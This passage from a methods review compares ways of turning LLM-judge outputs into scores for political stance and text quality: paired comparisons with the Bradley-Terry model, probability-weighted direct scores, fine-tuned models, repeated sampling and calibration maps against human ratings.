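People are often better at deciding which of two texts is more extreme than at giving either a number. A comparison also avoids the question of what "7" means. The researcher shows the judge two texts, asks which supports the proposition more strongly, and converts many such answers into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. This model gives each text i a position z and assumes that the probability of i winning against j is

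P(i beats j) = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_i) + e^(z_j))

How often each text wins depends only on the difference between their positions. If the difference is zero, each wins half the time, and the larger it is, the more often the text with the higher position wins.

Suppose a judge compares three texts about a railway. A demands it at any cost, B leans towards it, and C says it may be worth studying. The judge gives a probability of 0.80 that A is more supportive than B, 0.67 that B is more supportive than C, and 0.89 that A is more supportive than C. The odds are then about 4 to 1, 2 to 1 and 8 to 1. The gap in position is the natural logarithm of the odds, so A is 1.39 above B, and B is 0.69 above C. The third comparison is consistent with the first two, since 1.39 and 0.69 add up to 2.08, the logarithm of 8. On a scale with C at 0 and A at 1, B is at 0.33. Real answers are seldom this consistent,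 so the researcher uses a program to find the positions that make them most probable.

The distances in this example come entirely from the judge's uncertainty. If A always beat both B and C, and B always beat C, the data would give the order but no finite distances, because moving the texts further apart would always improve the fit. Overconfidence is therefore still a problem with paired comparison, although indirect comparisons through many other texts help.

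The positions also have no natural zero. Adding 5 to every z leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone can't show whether C supports the railway or opposes it. This matters little in a study of how negative advertisements are, but stance has a neutral point. To find it, a researcher has to include some texts whose stance people have already rated.

*Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025) uses paired comparisons to place US federal agencies on a scale from liberal to conservative. It asks three models which of two agencies people see as more liberal. It uses this method instead of direct scoring partly because the result doesn't depend on the unknown scale a model uses when it writes numbers. But the models had no texts to read, so the scores reflect what they had learned about the agencies' reputations.

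The main drawback of paired comparisons is how many there are to make. A collection of n texts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 4,950 for 100 texts and 499,500 for 1,000. Researchers don't have to compare every pair, as long as the comparisons they make link all the texts together. In *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) cite a target of n ln n pairs, about 461 for 100 texts, and had people compare 934. For 1,000 texts the target is about 6,900 pairs, while direct scoring takes 1,000 prompts.

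The number of prompts then doubles, because the judge should see each pair in both orders. *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2025) shows why, using 336 pairs of translations that people had rated as equally good. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had to choose, it picked the first translation 385 times and the second 287 times. When it could also declare a tie, it picked the first 220 times and the second 199 times.

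Robinson and colleagues used paired comparisons to check scores rather than produce them. They had 22 models directly score 23,228 arguments from the BBC programme *Question Time* from left (0) to right (100), and compared the order of 100 arguments with the order implied by people's comparisons. The best model's agreement with people was 0.86 on Krippendorff's alpha, which suggests that direct scores can order arguments well. The paper contrasts this with an agreement of 0.578 when people judged arguments one at a time, but the gap doesn't show that comparing is more reliable than scoring, because those people were deciding whether an argument was political at all.

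### Fine-tuning a small model on pairs

Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on examples of one task. Here the examples are pairs that people have compared, and the model learns to give the text they chose a higher score. For each pair, training tries to reduce the loss

loss = −ln σ(r_high − r_low)

where r_high is the model's score for the text that people put higher, r_low is its score for the other, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). If the model gives the two texts 1.2 and 0.2, the loss is 0.31. If it gives them 0.2 and 1.2, which is the wrong way round, the loss is 1.31, and training changes the model more. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with the positions now coming from a language model that reads the texts.

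The trained model scores one text at a time, so a new collection of 1,000 texts needs 1,000 scores and no comparisons. The main effort is in having people label the training examples. Like the stance classifiers of the 2010s, the model learns only the quality that those examples cover.

### The three methods on the same political texts

Licht and colleagues tested all of these methods on three sets of US political texts that people had compared in pairs for earlier studies:

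- 334 survey answers about immigration, compared for how much fear or worry they express (6,489 pairs)
- 935 campaign advertisements, compared for how negative they are about the candidates they mention (9,489 pairs)
- 3,499 statements from congressional hearings, compared for grandstanding, which means sending a political message instead of seeking information (38,348 pairs)

The test covered 100 texts from each set. The benchmark was each text's Bradley-Terry score, based on the human comparisons. The five judges were downloadable models of different sizes, three from the Qwen 2.5 family and two from Llama 3. Direct scores ran from 1 to 9.

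The written number was the weakest way to get a score overall, and both paired comparisons and weighting generally improved on it. Weighting helped nearly every model on the advertisements and hearings, and most models on the immigration texts. The table compares weighted direct scores with paired comparisons, with five examples in the prompt. Each cell gives the rank correlation (higher is better), then the root mean squared error on a scale from 0 to 1 (lower is better).

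| Model and method | Immigration fear | Negativity | Grandstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, pairs | 0.81 / 0.15 | 0.84 / 0.18 | 0.40 / 0.23 |
| Qwen 7B, weighted | 0.81 / 0.26 | 0.87 / 0.20 | 0.57 / 0.24 |
| Qwen 32B, pairs | 0.85 / 0.16 | 0.85 / 0.18 | 0.59 / 0.19 |
| Qwen 32B, weighted | 0.85 / 0.22 | 0.90 / 0.16 | 0.61 / 0.30 |
| Qwen 72B, pairs | 0.84 / 0.16 | 0.87 / 0.19 | 0.56 / 0.19 |
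| Qwen 72B, weighted | 0.87 / 0.20 | 0.92 / 0.17 | 0.66 / 0.29 |
| Llama 8B, pairs | 0.75 / 0.21 | 0.74 / 0.21 | 0.36 / 0.23 |
| Llama 8B, weighted | 0.78 / 0.27 | 0.90 / 0.20 | 0.61 / 0.39 |
| Llama 70B, pairs | 0.85 / 0.15 | 0.84 / 0.19 | 0.54 / 0.20 |
| Llama 70B, weighted | 0.84 / 0.28 | 0.90 / 0.25 | 0.65 / 0.30 |

Licht and colleagues conclude that weighted direct scoring works at least as well as paired comparisons and costs less. The table supports this conclusion for ordering texts, since weighted scores had the higher rank correlation in 12 of the 15 comparisons and tied in two more. But pairs had the smaller error in 12 of the 15, often by a wide margin. Based on these figures, a researcher who needs to know how far apart two texts are would have reason to prefer pairs.

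That advantage may be partly an artefact. The benchmark scores and the scores from the judge's comparisons both come from a Bradley-Terry model, while the direct scores come from a scale of 1 to 9. Two measures built the same way are likely to have similarly spaced values. The gap in error might be smaller with a benchmark of direct human ratings.

Paired comparisons help people a lot, but they didn't improve the models' ordering of the texts. Licht and colleagues attribute the human advantage to people's inconsistent use of a rating scale, which comparison avoids. A model scores each text separately with the same prompt, so fatigue and shifting standards don't affect its scores. Writing a single digit does lose detail, but weighting the possible scores by their token probabilities largely restores it. Comparison is also a harder task for small models, as Wang and colleagues suggested, and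 the smallest gained least from it here. Without examples in the prompt, Llama 8B's comparisons had a rank correlation of only 0.21 on grandstanding, against 0.57 for its weighted scores.

Weighted scores can put texts in a good order without measuring the distances between them well. On the advertisements, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B ordered the texts almost equally well, at 0.90 and 0.92, but Llama's error was 0.25 and Qwen's was 0.17. Llama 70B puts nearly all its probability on one number, so weighting barely moves its scores, which stay bunched near 0, 0.9 and 1. Tiny differences can still sort the texts within a bunch. If the model gives one text a probability of 0.98 for 6 and 0.02 for 7, and gives another 0.99 and 0.01, their scores are 6.02 and 6.01. Those scores rank the two texts but reveal little about how far apart they are. On the immigration texts, the smaller Llama 8B made 6 its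 most probable number about as often as Llama 70B did, but with a lower probability, so weighting smoothed its scores more.

Adding examples to the prompt could improve the rank correlation while increasing the error. For Llama 8B on grandstanding, five examples raised the correlation from 0.57 to 0.61 but more than doubled the error, from 0.16 to 0.39, so a researcher who checked only the correlation would have kept the examples.

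For fine-tuning, the most successful model was DeBERTa-v3-large, which is far smaller than the prompted models. The table uses the same two measures:

| Human-labelled pairs | Immigration fear | Negativity | Grandstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.79 / 0.28 | 0.86 / 0.23 | 0.67 / 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.83 / 0.23 | 0.88 / 0.20 | 0.70 / 0.21 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 / 0.19 | 0.89 / 0.19 | 0.73 / 0.22 |
| All available | 0.91 / 0.18 | 0.91 / 0.19 | 0.78 / 0.16 |
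| Best weighted direct scores | 0.87 / 0.18 | 0.92 / 0.13 | 0.66 / 0.16 |

The last row is a demanding comparison because the best correlation and the smallest error often came from different models or prompts. Even so, DeBERTa needed only 500 training pairs to order the hearing statements better than any prompted model. It needed 2,000 on immigration, and on the advertisements it stayed slightly behind even with 6,760. The errors were less predictable than the correlations and didn't always shrink as the training set grew.

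Licht and colleagues found that DeBERTa learned better from the human comparisons themselves than from scores derived from them. When trained on the scores, it needed more data and its error was unstable.

The benchmark limits how accurate any of these methods can appear. On the advertisements, experts' direct ratings had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the scores from human comparisons, lower than Qwen 72B's 0.91. Licht and colleagues also took pairs of immigration texts that the judge and the benchmark put in clearly opposite orders and asked four people to compare them again. The four sided with the judge in the vast majority of cases. Two of them had co-written the paper, so this evidence is suggestive but not independent.

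### When the probabilities are missing or misleading

Weighting requires access to token probabilities. Anyone who downloads a model has them, but companies that sell access to closed models provide few or none. OpenAI returned only the 20 most probable tokens for GPT-4o, and Licht and colleagues found that this list was typically missing at least one number on their scale for more than 90% of texts.

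This limit usually matters little for a weighted average. A missing number must be less probable than all 20 on the list, so its probability is below 1 in 21 and usually far lower. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), which also covers judges of images, had the same limit with Gemini 2.5 Flash and assigned missing numbers a probability of 0.00001. On a scale from 1 to 5, that value has almost no effect on the average. It matters more in a method that takes the logarithms of the probabilities as inputs, as that paper's does, because the arbitrary value becomes −11.5.

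A more dangerous problem arises when a model splits a two-digit number into separate tokens. Nadaf found that his judge's first token was always a single digit, so a program that read only that token would record a score of 85 as 8. His study discarded answers with a coherence score below 50, so this error would have made it discard every answer without an error message. On a stance scale from 1 to 10, the same error would record 10, full support, as 1, full opposition. Licht and colleagues avoided the problem by stopping their scale at 9. On a longer scale, the program has to multiply the probability of the first digit by the probability of the second digit given the first.

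The number also has to appear where the program reads the probabilities. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, studied judges that compare two responses. They found that three Qwen3 models didn't begin with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs, while two other models did this on fewer than 3%. A program can still extract the probabilities of the two verdicts at the first token in these cases, but they are unreliable. The extracted verdict flipped 89.7% of the time when the responses swapped places, compared with 47.5% when the judge was allowed to finish its answer. The formula for weighted scores has the same weakness, because it divides by the total probability of the numbers and so returns a normal-looking score even when that total is 0.01. Recording the total for each text is an easy way to detect this.

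If a judge reasons before scoring, its reasoning may contain digits that aren't the score, as in "step 2". *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* therefore searches for a label such as "Score:" and reads the digit that follows. A check of 300 outputs found no mistakes. But even when the right token is found, the reasoning has already narrowed the probability distribution over possible scores.

### Repeated sampling as a substitute

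When probabilities are unavailable, a researcher can run the same prompt many times and average the answers. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) uses 10 runs in such cases to estimate how models' own answers spread over a five-point agreement scale.

The average of sampled answers estimates the probability-weighted score, but it becomes more precise only slowly as answers are added. In the example with 0.5 on 6, 0.3 on 7 and 0.2 on 8, a single answer has a standard deviation of 0.78 around the true mean of 6.7. Averaging 8 answers reduces the standard deviation to 0.28, and averaging 100 reduces it to 0.08. Sampling also doesn't help much when the judge is overconfident. If it puts 0.98 on 6, all 8 answers will be "6" about 85% of the time.

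The estimate matches the model's probabilities only at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, which favours the more probable tokens, the same judge would average 6.45, and at 0 it would write "6" every time. Repeating a prompt at temperature 0 therefore tests whether the system is stable but doesn't reveal the distribution.

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, measured how much averaging several scores helps a model judge answer quality. Their judge had to find the best of four answers by scoring each from 1 to 10. Averaging eight scores instead of using one raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5%, at five times the cost, and most of the gain came with the first three samples. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model, reached 79.2% with eight samples, at 1.2 times the cost of a single score from GPT-5.4. Lail and Markham both work for a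 company that specialises in evaluation.

Like weighting, repeated sampling improves results by making the scores fine enough to break ties, which counted as wrong answers in this test. Ties fell from 20.4% of cases with one sample to 4.5% with eight. When the judge picked a single winner, its accuracy fell from about 90% with one sample to 85% with eight, presumably because the eight-sample figure includes the close cases that had previously tied.

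When a judge reasons before answering, sampling it repeatedly has an advantage over reading the probabilities once. Dadkhahi and colleagues note that the verdict is nearly certain once a line of reasoning is complete, so most of the variation is between lines of reasoning, and only new runs can capture it.

Their own contribution is a better way of combining the runs when the judge compares two texts and may declare a tie. A majority vote treats a result of 5 to 4 the same as 9 to 0. Dadkhahi and colleagues instead compute a margin,

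margin = ½ ln((wins for A + 1) / (wins for B + 1))

which is 0.09 for 5 to 4 and 1.15 for 9 to 0. They combine it with the share of ties in an extended Bradley-Terry model, and use a small human-labelled set to learn how large a margin should count as a real preference. On translations and graded answers, this gave smaller errors than majority voting throughout. Extra votes sometimes made the majority worse. On factual questions, going from 4 to 12 samples raised its error from 0.615 to 0.647, while the error of the fitted model fell from 0.487 to 0.451.

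### Pooling the distributions of several judges

A researcher with several judges can combine their distributions before computing a score. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, do this with six small models. A trained program decides how much weight each judge deserves for the text at hand, and the pooled probability of each score k is proportional to

exp((1/T) · Σ w_j · ln P_j(k))

where P_j(k) is judge j's probability for k, w_j is the judge's weight, and T controls how sharp the result is. Because this multiplies probabilities instead of adding them, it rewards scores that all the judges consider possible.

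Multiplying the judges' distributions also lets an overconfident judge nearly override the others, which is one reason the weights matter. Suppose one judge puts 0.999 on 4 and 0.001 on 5, while another puts 0.1 on 4 and 0.9 on 5. A simple average of their distributions gives a score of 4.45. Multiplying them, with equal weights and T set to 1, gives 4.09, so the second judge's preference for 5 almost disappears.

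On ratings of summaries, dialogue and other generated text, the trained weights raised the average rank correlation with human ratings from 0.304 for equal weights to 0.383. The best single judge for each combination of dataset and scale reached 0.341, and on the original ten combinations the trained weights' advantage over it could have been due to chance. With six more combinations, the average advantage was 0.039 and statistically significant. This is a modest gain for running six models and collecting the human ratings needed to train the weights. Using weighted scores instead of written ones helped in most of the valid comparisons that Liu and colleagues ran, and it doesn't require multiple models or human ratings.

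### When a better readout is not enough

All these methods assume that the model has information that is lost when it writes a number. Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, describe a case where this may be only partly true. They asked seven models how much emphasis eight parties in Japan and South Korea place on various issues, and checked the answers against professional coding of the parties' manifestos. The models were right 58.1% of the time when asked which of four parties emphasised an issue most, compared with 22.2% for always naming the same party. When asked to place one party on a four-level scale, they were right only 22.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% for always choosing the lowest level.

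The levels the models assigned still preserved much of the parties' order. Attia and Chudziak ranked the parties by these levels, and when the ranking singled out one party, it was the right one 52.8% of the time. Direct comparison was right in 60.0% of the same cases, but the difference could be due to chance. They conclude that the models had learned which parties care more about an issue, but not how much more. If so, a more precise way of extracting the score would not recover the level.

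This is weaker evidence against a judge that reads the text, because the models here answered from memory and the question was about emphasis rather than stance. Attia and Chudziak support their conclusion by showing that accuracy rose to 95.6% when the prompt stated the correct levels, but a model can repeat a level it has just read without knowing anything about the scale. The models may instead have used "moderate" and "core priority" differently from the coders, for whom a core priority meant more than 10% of a manifesto. Human ratings can help correct that kind of mismatch.

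## The case for mapping scores onto human ratings

Some researchers treat a judge as a measuring instrument with its own scale. It may consistently score higher than people do, for example giving 0.8 where they give 0.6. To correct for this, the researchers have people rate a modest sample of the texts, compare those ratings with the judge's scores, and fit a formula that converts the judge's other scores to the human scale. This doesn't change the model, so it also works with closed commercial models. It works with both written numbers and probability-weighted scores.

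Morandi, who compares a judge to an instrument in this way, thinks 50 to 100 labelled items are enough to fit a simple formula. The argument for mapping depends on the judge's errors being systematic. If a judge always scores lukewarm support 0.2 too high, a formula can subtract 0.2. But if it gives 0.8 to some lukewarm texts and some fervent ones, a formula based only on the score can't separate them.

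Almost all the experiments on this approach concern the quality of answers and summaries, not stance.

### Five ways to convert a score

Temperature scaling has a single parameter, T. It turns a score p between 0 and 1 into log-odds, divides by T and turns the result back into a score:

new score = σ(logit(p) / T)

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). For p = 0.9 and T = 1.89, the log-odds are 2.20, dividing by 1.89 gives 1.16, and the new score is 0.76. A score of 0.6 becomes 0.55, and 0.1 becomes 0.24. Values of T above 1 pull scores towards 0.5 and values below 1 push them outwards, but 0.5 itself never moves. (This T is separate from the temperature setting that controls random token choice.)

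To fit T, the researcher looks for the value with the lowest total cross-entropy over the human-labelled set. For one text with human rating y and new score q, the cross-entropy is

−[y ln q + (1 − y) ln(1 − q)]

The method comes from classification, where y is always 0 or 1. It also works with graded ratings, because the loss for a text is smallest when q equals y. If people rate a text 0.8, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.545, a score of 0.76 gives 0.505, and a score of 0.8 gives 0.500. Akbar and colleagues fitted T this way to graded stance labels for 80 remarks.

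Scores of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite log-odds, so no value of T changes them. A program can first replace 1 with 0.99 or 0.999, but with T = 1.89 those become 0.92 and 0.97. If a judge often gives a score of 1, this arbitrary choice determines the final scores of many texts.

Temperature scaling also assumes that the judge's neutral point is correct. Platt scaling drops this assumption by adding a shift, b:

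new score = σ(a · logit(p) + b)

This is the same as temperature scaling when b = 0 and a = 1/T. Keeping the same T but setting b = −0.5 changes a score of 0.9 to 0.66 and a score of 0.5 to 0.38. This adjustment suits a judge that scores neutral texts as mildly supportive. Some versions of the method use the raw score instead of its log-odds.

The shift can matter a great deal. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) combines several judges' verdicts on which of two answers is better, then calibrates the combined probability. Because the errors on one benchmark were lopsided, the average log loss (cross-entropy for yes-or-no outcomes) was 0.545 with temperature scaling and 0.012 with Platt scaling. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) also finds temperature scaling generally ineffective and argues that there is seldom a reason to leave the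 shift out.

A straight line is simpler still:

new score = α + β · score

The researcher picks α and β to minimise the squared error against the human ratings. A slope β below 1 draws the scores together and a slope above 1 spreads them out. Unlike Platt scaling, a straight line can produce scores outside the scale, so the program may have to set those scores to the nearest end of the scale.

These maps all assume a particular shape. Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher judge score should never lead to a lower new score, and finds the non-decreasing map with the smallest squared error. The program sorts the labelled texts by judge score. Wherever the human ratings fall from one text to the next, it averages neighbouring ratings until none of them falls.

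Quantile matching ignores which rating belongs to which text and compares only the two distributions:

new score = F_H⁻¹(F_J(score))

F_J gives the share of the judge's scores at or below a given value, and F_H⁻¹ returns the human rating with the same share at or below it. If 80% of the judge's scores are at or below 0.80, and 80% of the human ratings are at or below 0.55, then 0.80 becomes 0.55. The human ratings could come from different texts than the judge's scores, provided both sets of texts are random samples from the same collection. Heaping limits the method because texts with the same raw score get the same new score.

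### The maps on ten texts

The table shows ten invented texts about a railway, sorted by judge score. The judge's average score is 0.50, while the average human rating is 0.40. The judge's scores are also spread about one and a half times as widely as the human ratings.

| Text | People | Judge | Straight line | Isotonic | Quantile matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
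| B | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| E | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| F | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| G | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| H | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| I | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| J | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Mean absolute error | | 0.150 | 0.074 | 0.035 | 0.070 |

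The straight line that best fits the human ratings is 0.10 + 0.6 × score. It maps a judge score of 0.67 to 0.50, so this judge's neutral point is 0.67. Temperature scaling could not correct this offset. For example, people rate text F slightly opposed, at 0.40, but the judge scores it 0.65, and no value of T can bring that score below 0.5.

For quantile matching, the researcher sorts the ten human ratings and assigns them to the texts in the order of the judge's scores. The lowest score becomes 0.10, the next 0.15, and so on up to 0.75. The new scores therefore have the same distribution as the ratings. The straight line's scores have a standard deviation of 0.19, compared with 0.21 for the ratings. Quantile matching has the smaller absolute error here, but the straight line has the smaller squared error because quantile matching misses text H by more.

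Isotonic regression's large apparent advantage is misleading because the errors were measured on the same texts used to fit the maps. The method is flexible enough to fit noise in these ten ratings, such as the high one for H. It also gives H, I and J the same score, although the judge had scored them differently. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* reports this kind of overfitting in practice when the judges' combined scores take only a few values, which is what heaping produces.

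### The largest comparison so far

In November 2026, Subasic and colleagues tested 17 calibration methods on 62,621 scores from two large judges (GPT-5 and Kimi K3) and two smaller ones (GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-30B) across five datasets. People had rated the same answers, summaries and chatbot replies for quality on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers set aside 30% of the items for testing. Fourteen of the methods improved significantly on the raw scores.

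The table gives median results for seven of the methods. The distance column shows how far apart the distributions of scores and ratings are, in scale points. The figures for the raw judge follow from the improvements that Subasic and colleagues report.

| Method | Rank of 17 | Absolute error | Distance | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge | – | 0.77 | 0.36 | 42% |
| Quantile matching | 1 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% |
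| Dawid–Skene (estimates how often the judge confuses one rating with another) | 2 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 57% |
| Average of the labelled items with the nearest scores | 3 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 56% |
| Straight line | 9 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 56% |
| Median scaling (changes only the spread) | 11 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 45% |
| Isotonic regression | 12 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 57% |
| Platt scaling | 16 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 55% |

The ranks come from votes across datasets and measures, so they don't always follow the medians. Most of these methods have similar absolute error, so choosing a reasonable map matters more than choosing the best one. Median scaling is the clear exception. Like temperature scaling, it has one parameter that stretches or shrinks the scores around a fixed centre, so it can't correct a judge that is too strict or too lenient overall.

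The methods differ more clearly in the distance column. Isotonic regression and Platt scaling cut the error by at least a fifth but left the distribution further from the human one than the raw scores were. Calibrating for level conflicts with calibrating for distribution here because both methods aim for the average rating at each score.

Quantile matching's win deserves some caution. The top-ranked version is the researchers' own proposal, which updates the map after each new label. They report the best result such methods reached during labelling, whereas a method that fits once has only one result. Averaged over the whole labelling process, the proposal's error was 0.61, compared with 0.63 for the best method that fits once. The choice of error measures also helps quantile matching; a squared-error measure would have been more favourable to regression.

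Calibration left the judges' median rank correlation with people at 0.494, but it could still greatly reduce their absolute error because much of that error came from using the scale differently from people. It also lets small judges catch up with large ones on error, closing 84% of the gap between GPT-OSS-20b and GPT-5 and leaving a difference of 0.023. But two judges also get closer when calibration moves both of their scores towards the average rating, so a small gap in error doesn't show that the smaller model distinguishes answers equally well.

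The dataset affected the error more than the method, the judge or the number of labels did. On BiGGen Bench, where every item has its own grading instructions, no method got its error as low as most methods did on the other four datasets. A stance study with one target proposition resembles the easier datasets, while one that pools texts on fifty propositions resembles BiGGen Bench.

### Maps that use more than the score

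If two texts have the same score but different human ratings, only further information can separate them. One source is the explanation that the judge writes before its score. Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post-Hoc Score Calibration*, convert this explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and fit

new score = θ₁e₁ + θ₂e₂ + … + w · score + c

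where the e's are the numbers in the embedding. The fitting procedure penalises large weights, because an embedding is long and the labels are few. If the explanation says "praises the aim but doubts the cost", the map can learn that people rate such texts lower than the judge does. Unlike the five simpler maps, this one can change the order of the texts.

The 2025 version of the paper, *Quantitative LLM Judges*, shows how mixed the effect on order can be. With Prometheus, a small model trained for grading, as the judge, the map had 859 labelled summaries to learn from on one dataset and 2,030 labelled answers on another:

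| Scores | Summaries, squared error | Summaries, rank correlation | Answers, squared error | Answers, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus, raw | 6.35 | 0.32 | 2.23 | 0.15 |
| Prometheus, mapped | 2.63 | 0.29 | 1.43 | 0.24 |
| Llama 70B, raw | 5.14 | 0.48 | 1.80 | 0.39 |

On summaries, the map cut the squared error from 6.35 to 2.63 but made the ranking slightly worse. The mapped scores had a linear correlation of 0.32 with the human ratings, so they explain only about a tenth of the variation. Giving every summary the average human rating would have produced a squared error of at most about 2.9, so nearly all of the improvement came from matching the general level of the human ratings. Llama 70B has about twice the error of the mapped scores, but it is a good choice for researchers who want to know which summaries are better.

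Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, instead model the reasons for which people and judges differ. Their method, Bridge, assumes that people's ratings depend on a hidden quality Z_human and that the judge's scores depend on a distorted version of it:

Z_judge = β · Z_human + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …

The x's are measurable features of the text, such as its length, and each γ is the effect of a feature on the judge beyond its effect on people. Cutoffs c_k link the hidden quality to the rating scale. The probability of a human rating of k or lower is σ(c_k − Z_human). The program computes Z_judge from the probabilities the judge gives to each score, then fits the remaining parameters to the human labels. This produces a probability for every possible human rating and a single corrected score.

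Maia Polo and colleagues tested Bridge with six judges on graded answers and on users' choices between two chatbots. With 20 to 320 labels and no features, Bridge was more accurate and better calibrated than the raw scores. An ordinary logistic regression on the judge's probabilities also beat the raw scores, but Bridge performed as well or better.

The features mainly help explain how the judges' scores differ from people's. All six judges scored long answers lower than people did, which contradicts the common finding that judges favour longer answers. For GPT-4.1 on the graded answers, γ for length was −0.39, so an answer one standard deviation longer than average lost 0.39 on the judge's hidden scale. Bridge adds this 0.39 back before dividing by β. In a stance study, the features could include sarcasm, or the author's party if the judge scores one party's texts as more extreme. However,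 the researcher has to think of the right features, and Maia Polo and colleagues name a wrongly specified model as the method's main weakness.

### How many labels a map needs

As a rough guide from regression theory, a map with k free parameters fitted to n labels will have a squared error on new texts that exceeds that of the best map of the same kind by a fraction of about k/n. For a straight line, which has two free parameters, the excess is about 10% with 20 labels, 2% with 100 and 0.2% with 1,000. More labels soon stop helping because a line has only two parameters to estimate.

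Morandi's experiment shows this plateau. On a scale from 1 to 5, the raw scores had a mean absolute error of 0.738. Fitting a straight line reduced the error to 0.356 with 100 labels and 0.359 with 1,500. A neural network, which can fit a curve, reduced it to 0.340 with 100 labels and 0.320 with 1,500. The network matched the distribution of the ratings less closely than the line did with 100 labels, but more closely with 1,500. The test favoured the network because Morandi generated the judge's scores from a formula with a bend that no straight line can fit. The experiment also used GPT-4's ratings in place of human ones.

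Results with real judges suggest similar numbers. Subasic and colleagues found that, for methods that fit once, using the whole pool of labels instead of a tenth of it reduced error by only 4.3%. Judging by the dataset sizes, a tenth was between about 60 and 170 labels. For methods that update with each label, stopping after 100 left the error about 2% above its final level, and stopping after 200 left it about the same. Both rules worked better than trying to detect from the results when to stop.

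Combining several judges can require many more human labels. In *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) compared simple ways of combining up to seven judges with a table that stores the average human rating for every pattern of their scores. Seven judges that each give one of five scores can produce 78,125 patterns, most of which will never occur in the labelled set. The simple methods had lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons on real data, and clearly lower error in 11 of those. On artificial data where the right answer depended on a combination of six judges, the table became worthwhile only once the labels covered the patterns.

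Zhu and colleagues also point out that fitting is only one use for labels. Someone who tries five maps and keeps the best needs separate labels to choose between them, and others again to measure the error of the winner. A budget of 100 labels may therefore leave 60 for fitting. (For the average of a whole collection, which is a different problem, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends at least 30 labels per condition, and *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a way to work out the number.)

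A map fitted to very few labelled examples can fail badly. In *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (2026), a Platt fit to 20 examples produced a slope of about −773, and the negative slope reversed the scale. The raw scores, which came from a text-similarity model rather than a language-model judge, all lay between 0.476 and 0.522, so small chance differences determined the fit. Stance scores that cluster around the midpoint could cause the same failure. Researchers can guard against it by choosing labelled texts from the whole range of the judge's scores, then weighting them to reflect how common each score is.

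### Errors that a map leaves in place or adds

People rated text H the most supportive of the ten, at 0.75, but the judge scored it below I and J. Every map in that table keeps H below I and J or ties it with them, and more labels would not change this. Calibrating the scores will not change which speech in a debate ranks as the most radical, except by creating ties.

Quantile matching can also make a worthless judge look good. Suppose human ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the judge returns random numbers. After quantile matching, the judge's scores have the same distribution as the ratings, so a histogram would look perfect. But the scores would be off by 0.33 on average, while giving every text a score of 0.5 would reduce the average error to 0.25. A straight line fitted to the same judge would have a slope near zero, which would show that the scores don't track the ratings. Anyone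 who uses quantile matching should therefore also report how well the scores agree with the ratings text by text.

Regression has the opposite fault of pulling scores towards the mean. The spread of the scores after a straight-line fit is

spread of new scores = r × spread of human ratings

where r is the correlation between the judge's scores and the ratings. With r = 0.5, the new scores vary half as much as the ratings do. If both follow a bell curve and "strongly supportive" means more than one standard deviation above the average rating, people would put 16% of texts in that group. The fitted scores would put only 2% there. Each score is the best available guess for its text under a straight line, yet the scores together suggest that hardly anyone holds a strong view.

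A limit at the top of the scale can also compress scores. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a group of judges scored diagnoses about one point lower than expert panels did on a 1-to-5 scale. An isotonic map fitted to 330 expert scores removed the offset. But it raised every score while the maximum stayed at 5, and the difference between the best and worst sources of diagnoses shrank from 29% to 13%.

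Some maps make calibration itself worse when there is little error to correct, because a flexible map then mostly adds noise from the labelled set. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) tested several maps on texts from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. This task is closer to scoring stance than rating answer quality is, but the scores were the models' confidence in their labels, not the strength of a position. Platt scaling cut the expected calibration error of DeepSeek-V3.2's stated confidence from 0.170 to 0.031. For a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-7B, confidence derived from token probabilities started with an error of only 0.030. Platt scaling raised it to 0.124 and isotonic regression to 0.138, while temperature scaling left it almost unchanged at 0.029.

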